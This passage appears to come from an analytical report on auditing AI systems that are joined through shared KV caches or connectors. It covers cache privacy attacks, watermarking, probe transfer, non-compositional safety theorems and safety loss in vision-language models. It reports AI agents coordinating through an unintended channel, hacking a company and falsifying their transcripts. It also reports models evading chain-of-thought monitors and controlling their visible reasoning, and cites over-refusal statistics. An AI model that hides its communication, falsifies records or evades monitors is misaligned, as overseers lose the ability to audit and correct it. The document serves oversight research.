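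Auditing is harder when the tool is itself a model. Suppose the anchor sends a scan to a medical imaging model and gets back the words "no lesion". An auditor can confirm that a calculator was right by repeating square(16), but repeating the imaging call shows at most that the model gives the same answer twice. Even a repeated call may return a different answer if the model samples its words at random or its owner has updated it. The imaging model may also have called other tools, and those calls appear in the anchor's log only if someone arranged for them to be recorded. To trace an error, the auditor needs the exact version and settings of the imaging model and some way to examine what happened inside it.

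### How far stored text can take an outsider

Incomplete text records can be enough to reconstruct events in detail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after exchanging text messages through a channel that OpenAI had not intended. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

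From this material, the investigators worked out when the exchange began, how many agents took part (roughly 1,200), how the subjects of their messages changed from hour to hour, and which agents assigned work to which. They estimated that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this agent. The investigators did not need to know beforehand that such an agent existed. To explain why agents acted as they did, however, they relied on the reasoning in the transcripts as well as the messages.

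Even readable text took much interpretation. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. A small part of the communication was missing. Agents had also made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts, and a log is much better evidence when the system it describes cannot write to it.

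### Exchange through caches

If those agents had exchanged KV caches, the investigators could have stored the traffic but not read it, and a search for an agent's name would have found nothing. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, so every token requires 73,728 numbers. At two bytes per number, 70,000 messages of 100 tokens each would fill about one terabyte, which is easy to store.

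A cache can also carry more than the sender's message. If an agent has read a private document, the keys and values in its cache reflect that document too. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this private input an attacker could recover by training a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the input from the shared caches. When four Qwen3-4B agents worked in sequence on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of privacy violations by agents, the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time.

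LCGuard puts a trained transformation between the sender and the receiver. Training alternates between two steps. First, the decoder gets better at reconstructing the private input. Then the transformation changes so as to reduce this quantity:

task error − β × reconstruction error

The minus sign rewards the transformation for making reconstruction worse, and β sets how much weight this gets relative to task performance. In the same test, attack success fell to 21.6%, while task accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 71.0% and a helpfulness score from 0.78 to 0.71. With Gemma-2-9B, attack success fell from 88.5% to 20.5%. A rival method that adds random noise to the caches reduced attack success to 33.2% on Qwen3-4B, but task accuracy dropped to 42.0%.

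The comparison with PrivAct, a method that trains agents to respect privacy in what they do and write, is the most useful one for auditing. PrivAct raised the paper's general privacy score from 0.42 to 0.82, but the attack on the caches still succeeded 84.5% of the time. An auditor who looked only at visible output could easily have approved that system.

All these rates depend on the attacker. In a separate test of LCGuard, attack success rose from 28.5% with a simple decoder to 36.5% with a stronger one, which still had only four layers. Some of the paper's other figures look doubtful. For LLaMA-8B and Qwen3-8B, attack success and helpfulness are identical to three decimal places on two different benchmarks, which is very unlikely for separate measurements.

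The attacks show that outsiders can recover some information from a cache. The decoder recovers the kind of private input it was trained to recover, but it does not show which parts of the cache the receiver used or what the receiver did with them. LCGuard makes the private content harder for both attackers and auditors to recover.

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) addresses a different problem, how to check that a cache is genuine, by hiding a watermark in the cache. In each layer, a secret code selects 16 of the 128 numbers in every key and value vector and assigns each a plus or minus sign, which varies from token to token. The sender adds a small amount to the numbers marked plus and subtracts it from those marked minus. A verifier with the same code multiplies the received numbers by the expected signs. This makes the small changes in a genuine cache all positive, whereas with the wrong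 code they cancel out. The verifier averages the results into a score, S, and accepts the cache if S is above 0.01.

The researchers ran 500 mathematics problems through four agents built on Qwen3-4B, which gave 1,500 transfers. Genuine caches scored at least 0.291, and with the wrong code the score never exceeded 0.007, so an attacker who lacks the code has little chance of forging a cache. The agents answered 92.4% of the problems correctly with the watermark and 92.0% without it, so the watermark did not noticeably affect accuracy. When the code also depended on the question, the check rejected 499 of 500 caches that an attacker had copied from an earlier question.

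Beheshti and Xu report 100% detection under every cache alteration they tried, but they were detecting the watermark, not the alterations. Under their rule, an altered cache passes if the verifier still finds the watermark. The table gives average scores for some of these tests.

| Change to the cache | Score S | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Compression to 8-bit numbers | 0.296 | 93.0% |
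| Moderate noise in the values | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Strong noise in keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |
| Targeted shift in keys and values | 0.302 | 1.4% |

All of these caches score above 0.01. Raising the threshold would not help, because harmless compression lowers the score more than the targeted shift does, even though the shift ruined nearly all the answers.

The scores of individual layers are more informative. When the researchers added noise to the values in layers 19 to 35, the score fell in all 17 of those layers and in none of the other 19. However, they compared altered caches with the originals across 500 problems, whereas a verifier in a working system has only the cache it received. The drops were also small, for instance from 0.136 to 0.122 in layer 19. Beheshti and Xu suggest comparing each layer with typical values measured beforehand, but they do not test how well this works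 on a single cache.

Standard cryptography already catches changes made in transit. Beheshti and Xu describe a system by Brito and Baquero that attaches an authentication code to each cache. It accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The system also sends a short readable text with each cache, but an attacker can corrupt the cache and leave the text intact, so reading the text is no substitute for reading the cache.

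An authentication code does not help if a compromised sender authenticates a misleading cache. KVMARK covers part of this case. When an agent ignored its input and made up its own cache, the watermarks of earlier agents were missing in at least 495 of 500 runs. But an agent that reads its input, keeps the watermarks and adds misleading content would pass this check. LCGuard limits what an attacker can extract from a cache and KVMARK checks where the cache came from, but neither translates its content into words.

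### Carrying probes from one model to another

Researchers have ways to read hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states to detect one property, such as whether a text is about medicine. A sparse autoencoder breaks hidden states down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Each model normally needs its own probes and autoencoders, which would be expensive for a company with dozens of attached models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that some of this work can be transferred from one model to another.

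Their method feeds the same text to models A and B and learns a matrix P and a fixed vector b that convert the hidden states of one into those of the other:

h_B ≈ h_A × P + b

A second map is trained at the same time in the opposite direction, with a penalty if mapping a state there and back does not recover the original. The projection in CALM's connector does much the same arithmetic, but it is trained to improve answers rather than to copy the other model's states faithfully.

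Chen and colleagues joined models of different sizes from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. Across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and transferred through the map worked about as well on the larger model as a probe trained there directly. They also transferred steering vectors, which push a model towards some behaviour when added to its hidden states. Vectors for answering in a particular language transferred well between the Gemma models for some languages and poorly for others. Sparse autoencoders needed further training after the transfer, but starting from a transferred one reduced the computation needed to reach high accuracy by 30% to 50%.

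An auditor might therefore develop probes on one well-studied model and use them to monitor what other models send it. The main obstacle is that the experiments paired models from the same family with a shared tokenizer, whereas composed systems often join models of different origins. Tools built on a small model will also miss features that only the larger one has. In GPT-2, features related to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features related to meaning, which auditors usually care about, tended to transfer either well or badly. The experiments used hidden states, not KV caches. The method may extend to caches, since each layer computes its keys and values from hidden states, but this needs testing.

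Even a perfect probe detects only what its makers thought to look for. A set of probes might have raised an alarm about the agents in METR's investigation, but it would not have shown who was assigning work to whom unless someone had already built a probe for that.

### Readable reasoning is an imperfect record too

Text can also be hard to monitor reliably. Many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring has become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had instructed them to. It found no evidence that the models hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Overall, Astra was less likely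 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

The trend still worries people at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, a member of its technical staff, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to the technology news site The Stack. Forkast, another news site, reports that the rate at which the model could control its written reasoning rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. It also reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that generally passes hidden states through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. If that is right, a single model can raise the same difficulty as a composed system, because more of its computation produces no text to read.

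These findings weaken the case for text, but they apply more to a model's reasoning than to the messages it sends. Written reasoning may leave out whatever led to the model's answer. With a text interface, the receiving model gets nothing from the sender except the message, so an auditor who has the message has everything that passed between them. The auditor may still misjudge why the sender wrote it or miss a coded meaning. A stored cache is also a complete record of what passed, but its form is made for the receiving model rather than for people.

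### What would settle the question

A direct comparison would show whether people can read hidden exchanges between models well enough to audit them. Researchers could have two models exchange text in one condition and caches in the other. The sender's prompt would mix facts, instructions and private details, only some of them relevant to the task. Auditors who cannot see this prompt would then write down what the sender passed on and predict what the receiver would do. They would use the text log in the first condition, and the caches with any probes and decoders they chose in the second.

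Some of the planted content should be of a kind the decoders were not trained to find, since probes are likely to fail there. Auditors should also get some caches with nothing planted in them, so that researchers can measure how often auditors report content that isn't there. When auditors claim that a cache contains an instruction, researchers should remove it and check whether the receiver behaves differently, because a decoder can recover information that the receiver never used. A harder test would join models from different families and train some senders to hide content from the decoders.

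If the auditors did about as well with caches as with text, the main objection to hidden exchange would be much weaker. If they found only the kinds of content their decoders had learned to detect, caches could be used to raise alarms about known dangers, but not to carry out an open-ended investigation like METR's. Developers who wanted outsiders to be able to investigate incidents would then have to make their models exchange text, even where caches are faster or more accurate.

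## The view that tests of the parts cannot certify the whole

Critics argue that testing two models separately, however good the tests are, can never guarantee that the models will be safe once joined. Auditors who cannot read what passes between the models might still use such tests, which would be cheap because a company could reuse a model's results in every system that contains it. The critics' position draws on the study of industrial disasters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies it to AI, arguing that safety is a property of a whole system in use, including the people and organisations around it.

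*Safety is Non-Compositional*, a preprint by Cosimo Spera from March 2026, turns this position into a theorem.

### Two safe sets and one joint rule

Spera describes a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. A capability is something the system can do or obtain, such as searching for flights. Each rule has one or more preconditions and a result, and it takes effect only when the system has all the preconditions. The system keeps every capability it gains.

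A system's closure is the set of all capabilities it can reach. It is found by starting with the capabilities the system has, applying every rule whose preconditions are all present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. Spera's example is a travel assistant that at first can only interpret a request and look up the customer's profile. Interpreting the request unlocks a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check. The profile and the two searches together unlock price comparison, which leads to bookings. After five rounds the assistant has 12 capabilities, the last of which is a discounted package that requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and insurance.

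Now suppose that some capabilities are forbidden. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of them. The smallest case that proves the theorem has three capabilities, u1, u2 and the forbidden f, and one rule:

u1 and u2 → f

An agent that has only u1 is safe, because the rule cannot take effect without u2 and the agent's closure is just u1. An agent that has only u2 is safe for the same reason. Together they have both preconditions, so the rule takes effect and the closure is u1, u2 and f. Two safe sets have combined into an unsafe one, which completes the proof. No test of either agent alone could have found f, because neither can reach it without the other.

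Engineers often draw dependencies as one-to-one arrows, where an arrow from u to v means that having u is enough to get v. Such a graph cannot express the joint rule. An arrow to f from either u1 or u2 would wrongly show that one agent could reach f alone. Without those arrows, the graph shows no way to reach f, even when the agents work together.

Two safe agents always make a safe pair in a one-to-one graph. Anything the pair can reach lies at the end of a chain of arrows that starts from a single capability, and the agent that brought that capability could have followed the chain alone. Spera grants that an engineer can add an artificial node meaning "u1 and u2 together", but only someone who already knew about the joint rule would think to add it.

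### The connector as a third precondition

CALM's arithmetic on code words has the same form, since one model had the numbers and only the other could calculate. If someone had forbidden this ability, the rule might seem to be "numbers and arithmetic → arithmetic on code words". But two models stored on the same computer exchange nothing, so the rule needs a third precondition:

numbers and arithmetic and a trained connector → arithmetic on code words

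The third precondition helps the auditor, because a connector is a separate set of weights that the auditor can look for. Forty models make 780 possible pairs, but an auditor who watches for connectors has to test only the pairs that someone has joined.

A text relay between the same two models would give most of the same ability without a trained connector. There is therefore a second rule, with a text channel in place of the connector, and almost any deployment can satisfy it. Spera treats each capability as either present or absent, but a real system may succeed 20% or 84% of the time, so someone has to decide what score counts as having the ability.

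### Agents that are safe until a message arrives

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a related result about agents that send each other messages. For example, a "sender" might send one fixed number and stop, while a "waiter" runs a dangerous program if it receives one particular number and otherwise does nothing. Each is safe alone, since the sender never runs a program and the waiter never receives a message. Together they are unsafe if the sender's number is the one that triggers the waiter, and safe otherwise.

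So no list of approved agents can be exactly right. With an exact list, a pair would be safe if and only if both agents were on it. Sender 1 is safe with waiter 2, and sender 2 is safe with waiter 1, so all four must be on the list, even though sender 1 and waiter 1 are unsafe together. A stricter list that excluded all waiters would prevent the danger, but it would also rule out many safe pairs.

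The waiter counts as safe on its own only because nobody sends it any messages. A component test that tried every possible message would reveal that it is unsafe. Real agents can receive too many different messages to test them all, and the number is even larger if the messages are hidden states.

An auditor could in principle avoid this problem by testing the whole system. If every agent has limited memory and its tools always finish, the system must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and the auditor could run it until then. However, the number of steps can grow as N^n, where N is the number of states each agent can be in and n is the number of agents. With 10,000 states per agent, two agents could need 100 million steps and five could need 10^20. Franco and Gershenson accept that people can build safe agents, but they think complete verification is impractical.

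### How common joint dependencies are

Spera looked for joint dependencies in 900 trajectories, which are records of the steps and tool calls in a task, from two public benchmarks. He found at least one in 42.6% of the trajectories (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. TaskBench comes with dependency labels. For ToolBench, a program inferred them, and two people who labelled a tenth of the sample by hand largely agreed with each other. Spera announces results for four benchmarks, but two are listed as pending in his table.

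These figures show that joint dependencies are common in tool use, so one-to-one graphs describe it poorly. In a further test on trajectories where tools responded at different speeds, a planner based on such a graph started steps before all their preconditions were ready in 21.4% of the cases with joint dependencies.

The figures include harmless joint dependencies, such as a travel plan that needs both a flight and a hotel, so they do not measure danger. Spera does not claim that any of the trajectories led to a safety incident. Estimating the risk would require the share of joint rules that lead from permitted capabilities to a forbidden one, and nobody has measured that share.

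### An audit map for known rules

An auditor who knows all the rules can easily check the whole system. Spera gives an algorithm that counts each rule's missing preconditions, lowers the count whenever a new capability meets one, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with three preconditions each, this takes roughly 16,000 steps.

The auditor can also prepare a list of minimal unsafe sets, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if any one member is removed. In the smallest case the list has two entries: the pair u1 and u2 together, and the forbidden f on its own. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include every member of at least one entry. Preparing the list can take a very long time, but the auditor needs to do it only once for a given set of rules.

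The paper's most ambitious proposal is an audit map that can be computed quickly for any agent. The map lists what the agent can already do by combining its capabilities, which capabilities it could gain with one safe addition, and which additions would unlock the most. Spera claims that the map covers everything the agent could safely acquire.

The proof of this claim has a gap. It assumes that every safe series of additions starts with a capability that completes some rule. If a rule needs two capabilities that the agent lacks, neither completes it alone, so neither has to appear among the next steps, even though the agent could safely acquire one and then the other. The three-capability example also contradicts another of the paper's theorems, that additions bring diminishing returns. Adding u2 to an agent with nothing gives one new capability, but adding it to an agent that has u1 gives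 two, u2 and f. These errors don't affect the main proof or the closure algorithm, but the map needs correction before anyone relies on it.

A larger difficulty is obtaining the rules. Documentation often lists what an ordinary software tool needs, but a learned connection usually has no such list. Bansal and colleagues found out what CALM could do by running the composed system, which is the system test that the map was supposed to make unnecessary.

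Spera suggests in the abstract that the rules can be learned from logs of on the order of n^(2k)/ε trajectories, where n is the number of capabilities, k is the largest number of preconditions in a rule, and ε is the permitted error. For 100 capabilities, two preconditions and an error of 10%, that is about a billion trajectories. Spera lists the problem as open in a later section.

### Objections to the theorem

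Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians described the same behaviour of joint rules in the 1970s, and computer security specialists have studied for decades how harmless permissions combine into harmful ones. His contribution is to apply this mathematics to AI agents. The paper is a preprint by one author, who works at a company called Minerva CQ and says a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. These are reasons to want outside review of the map and the data, but they don't affect the proof, which anyone can check in a minute.

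A more serious objection is that the lack of a general guarantee does not make any particular system unsafe. The theorem shows only that some combinations of safe parts are unsafe, not how many. Similarly, doctors check combinations of medicines because some that are safe alone are dangerous together, but they still prescribe most combinations.

There is evidence of this problem in language models that exchange only text. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse combinations of individually safe models more successfully than any one of them alone.

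### Certifying parts under stated assumptions

Engineers who verify conventional software have a partial answer. They certify each part against a contract, which states what the part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If another team proves that the policy service always supplies valid information, it follows that refunds stay within the limit, and nobody has to test every way the two could interact.

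This approach works for ordinary code. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents direct a conventional checker that verifies programs function by function against such contracts. The system has found confirmed bugs in real device drivers and other heavily tested code.

Contracts are compatible with Spera's theorem. In his smallest case, the first agent's contract would have to include the assumption that nothing else in the system supplies u2. Joining the agents breaks that assumption, so the certificate no longer applies. Spera objects that contracts check a fixed system against a property chosen in advance, while his method covers systems that keep gaining capabilities. But both approaches require someone to have foreseen the dangerous interaction, because his method needs the rules and a contract needs the right assumptions.

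Language models are harder to certify because the same input can produce different outputs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes adapting contracts to such models as an open challenge and finds no general method for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for contracts that state the probability that a guarantee will hold. If two parts each keep their guarantees in 99% of cases, both keep them at the same time in at least 98% of cases, even if their failures are related.

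A test result of 99% is valid only for inputs like those in the test. If a developer certifies that a language model refuses harmful requests in text, the certification may no longer hold once a connector alters the model's hidden states.

### Safety training after a vision encoder is attached

Vision-language models are the best place to check whether tests of the parts can certify the whole. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with text, and later add a vision encoder to many of them. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reported that refusal weakens after this step, and attributed the change to hidden states shifting away from those the model produces for text.

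Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained probes on the hidden states of two vision-language models to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Each request had two versions, one with an image and one with a caption in its place. The probes were right about 90% of the time on the text versions but only about 65% of the time on the image versions. A probe trained on the text versions and applied to the image versions classified about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe. So the hidden states for a harmful request with an image often resemble those for a harmless request in text.

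The researchers also measured how often five models gave harmful answers to requests from 13 categories. The table gives the percentages for requests in plain text, requests with a generated picture, and requests with part of the wording shown in an image. The last column gives the results for the third condition after a repair.

| Model | Text | Picture | Wording in image | Wording in image, repaired |
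|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2 | 45.4 | 69.3 | 39.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2 | 37.8 | 60.5 | 32.1 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 43.3 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2 | 49.3 | 74.4 | 45.4 |

MiniGPT-4's developers kept the language model frozen and trained only a projector. The system's rate still rose by 19 points when part of the wording was in an image, so freezing the language model's weights did not preserve its refusals.

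A generated picture, however, lowered the average rate of harmful answers in three of the five models. Rates in individual categories changed greatly in both directions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, pictures raised the rate for illegal activity from 10.2% to 25.1% and lowered it for malware from 59.6% to 18.8%. A text-only test would have underestimated the risk for illegal activity and overestimated it for malware.

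The repair uses a direction s in the hidden states, which runs from the average unsafe text request to the average safe one. Let x be the hidden state for a request with an image, and m the difference between x and the hidden state for the same request with a caption. The repair removes the part of m that lies along s:

new x = x − ((m · s) / |s|²) × s

The repair keeps everything else the image contributed, and scores on ordinary image tests hardly changed. With the repair, all five models gave fewer harmful answers than they had given to plain text. But they still gave many, because their rates of harmful answers to plain text were high to begin with. The count is rough because Zou and colleagues treated any answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful.

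### The same request with and without a blank image

Newer models do not follow one pattern. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models each request twice, once as text alone and once with a blank image attached. The image was always the same, so it gave no information about the request. The table gives percentages without and with the image, for 100 requests of each kind. The harmless requests concern deception or harassment and only sound harmful.

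| Model | Refusals of harmless requests | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |

The image made the first three models much more cautious and made Pixtral much less safe. With Pixtral, 37 requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one, and four went from harmful to safe. Harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B also rose, by 39 points. The changes in the other three models were small enough to be due to chance.

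Claude Sonnet 4.6's extra caution led to 18 fewer harmful answers per 100 harmful requests but 51 more refusals per 100 harmless ones. When one sensitive request in 100 is harmful, that caution is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 280 times as bad as a needless refusal (99 × 51/18).

Zhang and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the increase in refusals. Company filters could not account for all of it, because Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that the researchers ran themselves without any filter, refused 28 to 32 points more harmless requests in three separate runs. Longer prompts did not explain it either, since adding the same amount of irrelevant text had no such effect. In the three hosted models that became more cautious, an instruction to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase.

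In these results, an image did not weaken refusal by a consistent amount, so an auditor could not allow for its effect with a fixed correction. Even within one family of models, needless refusals rose by 8 points in the oldest of three generations, 1 point in the next and 28 in the newest, so a test of one version would have been a poor guide to its successor.

Zhang and colleagues compared finished models with and without an image, not each language model before and after its developers attached the encoder. Their results show that a text-only test can badly misjudge a vision-language model, but they do not separate the effect of attaching the encoder from that of later training. Zhang and colleagues also mention Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), which found that tests with images revealed much more loss of safety after fine-tuning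 than text-only tests of the same model.

### Repairs need system tests too

Other repairs have done well. *V-DEAL* (2026) found that models often recognise a danger in a video but fail to refuse the request that comes with it. A prompt to summarise the visual evidence before deciding reduced the rate of harmful answers to zero in three models, on a test of 2,510 examples.

*HazardArena* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and instructions. After training on examples of refusal, one model's success rate on unsafe tasks fell from 22% to 1% and another's from 33% to 4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same. *HazardArena* also tested leaving the controller frozen and adding a separate model to block dangerous actions. The added model caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property, so a test on fire hazards alone would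 have missed the failure.

A repair that works on one model may not work on another. Zou and colleagues' method depends on a clear direction separating safe from unsafe requests. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) studied models that, when given safety instructions, decline image questions they could otherwise answer. The hidden states of refused and answered questions were clearly separate in Qwen3-VL, less so in LLaVA-1.6, and largely overlapping in Phi-3-Vision. Removing one direction may therefore do little for a model like Phi-3-Vision, or have side effects.

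### What would settle the question

The theorem is correct, so what remains is how often component tests mislead in practice. Researchers could find out by running component tests and system tests on the same hazards. For each hazard they would write matching harmful and harmless requests and put them to:

- the original language model, in text
- the attached model alone, if it can respond
- the composed system, in text with the connector switched off
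- the composed system with an uninformative input through the connector, such as a blank image
- the composed system with the relevant information arriving through the connector

If the anchor is frozen, its results with the connector off should match those of the original model, apart from random variation. Any change in the fourth condition comes from the connection itself, and any further change in the fifth comes from what passes through it.

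Before testing the system, auditors should use the component results to predict how it will behave on each hazard. The pairings they test should include models from different families and several generations of each. The samples must also be large, because a system that gives no harmful answers to 100 requests could still have a true harmful-answer rate of about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a harmful answer.

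If the predictions proved accurate for nearly all pairings and hazards, auditors could rely mainly on component tests and run system tests only for the most dangerous abilities. If the errors were as large and varied as those in the blank-image experiment, auditors would have to run a system test for every new connector and for every new version of a model it joins.

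## Whether gains from shared caches come from the other model

Several things could explain why a language model answers more questions correctly after receiving another model's KV cache. The cache may bring useful information from the other model, which is the explanation papers on cache sharing usually give. But joining two models also adds trained weights, changes what the receiving model attends to and often gives it extra computation, and any of these could raise its score. CALM had the same problem, since attaching a model with random weights was enough to produce more than half of its gain on HumanEval.

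If the gain from a shared cache comes from the other model, a developer should look for a better model, and an auditor should ask what else the current one can pass on. If the gain comes from the added weights, the developer could drop the other model and save the cost of running it.

Papers on cache sharing call the attached model the sender or sharer, and the anchor the receiver.

### How Cache-to-Cache combines two caches

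In October 2025, Fu and colleagues published Cache-to-Cache (C2C), which joins two frozen models that read the same prompt. They first ran two experiments to check that the idea could work.

In one C2C experiment, a single model read worked examples before each question in MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This raised its accuracy from 58.4% to 63.4%. When the examples' part of the cache was deleted after the model had read the question but before it answered, accuracy was still 62.3%. Reading the examples had changed the question's own keys and values, and this change alone produced about four-fifths of the gain, so a cache can improve without getting longer. The effect varied by layer. Replacing the question's cache with this changed version one layer at a time lowered accuracy for 26 of the 28 layers and raised it by at most 0.1 points for the other two. Replacing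 several of the best layers together worked slightly better than replacing all of them, which is why C2C has a separate gate for each layer.

In the other experiment, they trained a small network to convert the last layer's cache of Qwen3-4B into that of Qwen3-0.6B (the names give the number of weights in billions). In a plot, the converted caches fall within the region that the smaller model's own caches occupy. This is weak evidence because the training directly rewarded resemblance to the smaller model's caches, the plotted examples came from the dataset used for training, and the plot does not show whether the smaller model can use the converted caches.

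C2C itself computes a new cache for each layer n of the receiver:

new C_n = C_n + F_n(C_n, C_sharer)

C_n is the receiver's own cache at that layer, C_sharer is the sender's cache at the matching layer, and F_n is a trained network called the fuser. The fuser joins the two caches end to end, passes them through trained layers, and scales the result by amounts that depend on the input. The layer's gate then either adds the result to the receiver's cache or blocks it. If a number in the receiver's cache is 0.8 and the fuser produces −0.3, the receiver uses 0.5 when the gate is open and 0.8 when it is closed.

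The two models may differ in depth and in tokenizer. C2C pairs their layers backward from the last until the shallower model has none left. To match tokens, it tokenizes the text of each receiver token with the sender's tokenizer and, if this produces several tokens, uses the longest.

Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 general question-and-answer examples to improve the receiver's predictions of the answer. For a Qwen3-0.6B receiver and a Qwen2.5-0.5B sender, the fuser has 478 million trained weights, about 80% as many as the receiver.

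The equation allows a gain without any help from the sender. The fuser's inputs include the receiver's own cache, so training could produce a fuser that improves that cache and makes little use of the sender's.

### How much a copy of the receiver achieves

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues connected Qwen3-0.6B to each of three senders and tested the pairs on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The receiver alone averaged 37.0%, and the pairs averaged between 46.6% and 48.8%. The paper's headline gain of 6.4% to 14.2% over individual models is in percentage points. Both ends of that range compare a pair with its sender alone, with the 6.4-point gain over Qwen2.5-0.5B and the 14.2-point gain over Llama3.2-1B. The pairs also scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher with C2C than when they exchanged text.

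The comparison with text was uneven. The prompt instructed the sender to write one sentence of background knowledge without giving the answer. The cache had no such restriction, so it could reflect whatever the sender had computed about the answer while reading the question.

C2C's advantage over text is clearer in speed. A question from MMLU-Redux took 445 milliseconds with C2C and 1,596 with text when Qwen2.5-0.5B was the sender. With text, the sender spent 1,312 of those milliseconds writing its message. C2C was between 1.5 and 14.4 times as fast as text across the three senders. The largest speedup was with Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no instruction training and often ignored the prompt and wrote at length.

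Fu and colleagues also checked how much of the gain required a different model. They fine-tuned the whole receiver without a sender, and separately trained C2C with a second copy of the receiver as the sender. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with averages calculated from the paper's scores.

| Version | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Redux | C-Eval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
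| Receiver alone | 39.2 | 41.0 | 35.5 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Receiver, fine-tuned | 45.8 | 47.7 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 41.5 |
| C2C, sender is a copy of the receiver | 50.6 | 52.5 | 42.2 | 40.3 | 46.4 |
| C2C, sender is Qwen2.5-0.5B | 52.6 | 54.5 | 42.9 | 41.8 | 48.0 |

C2C gained 11.0 points with a different model as sender and 9.5 points with a copy of the receiver, so about 86% of the gain did not depend on anything that only the other model knew. Fu and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not come purely from added trainable weights. That is fair, because the different model did better on all four tests. But using a different model added only 1.5 of the 11.0 points, and the paper gives no margins of error.

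The choice of sender also made little difference. Replacing Qwen2.5-0.5B with Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many weights, raised the average by less than one point. The receiver could not answer from the converted cache alone. When that cache replaced the receiver's own cache instead of adding to it, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

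The best evidence that C2C can draw on the sender comes from a more complex fuser in the paper's appendix. With Qwen3-4B as the sender, this version answered 81.0% of the ARC-Challenge science questions correctly. The sender alone scored 87.5%, the receiver alone 41.0%, and the ordinary fuser 60.2%. Full fine-tuning had raised the receiver only to 47.7%, so it probably needed the larger model to reach 81.0%. The researchers did not test this fuser with a copy of the receiver as the sender, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the larger model.

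A sender can also pass on its mistakes. On one accounting question, Qwen3-0.6B alone chose the right answer, $2,500. When it was connected to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had wrongly chosen $3,700, it also chose $3,700. One example could be a coincidence, but a researcher could look for the same pattern in thousands of questions.

### Systems that pass caches without a trained connector

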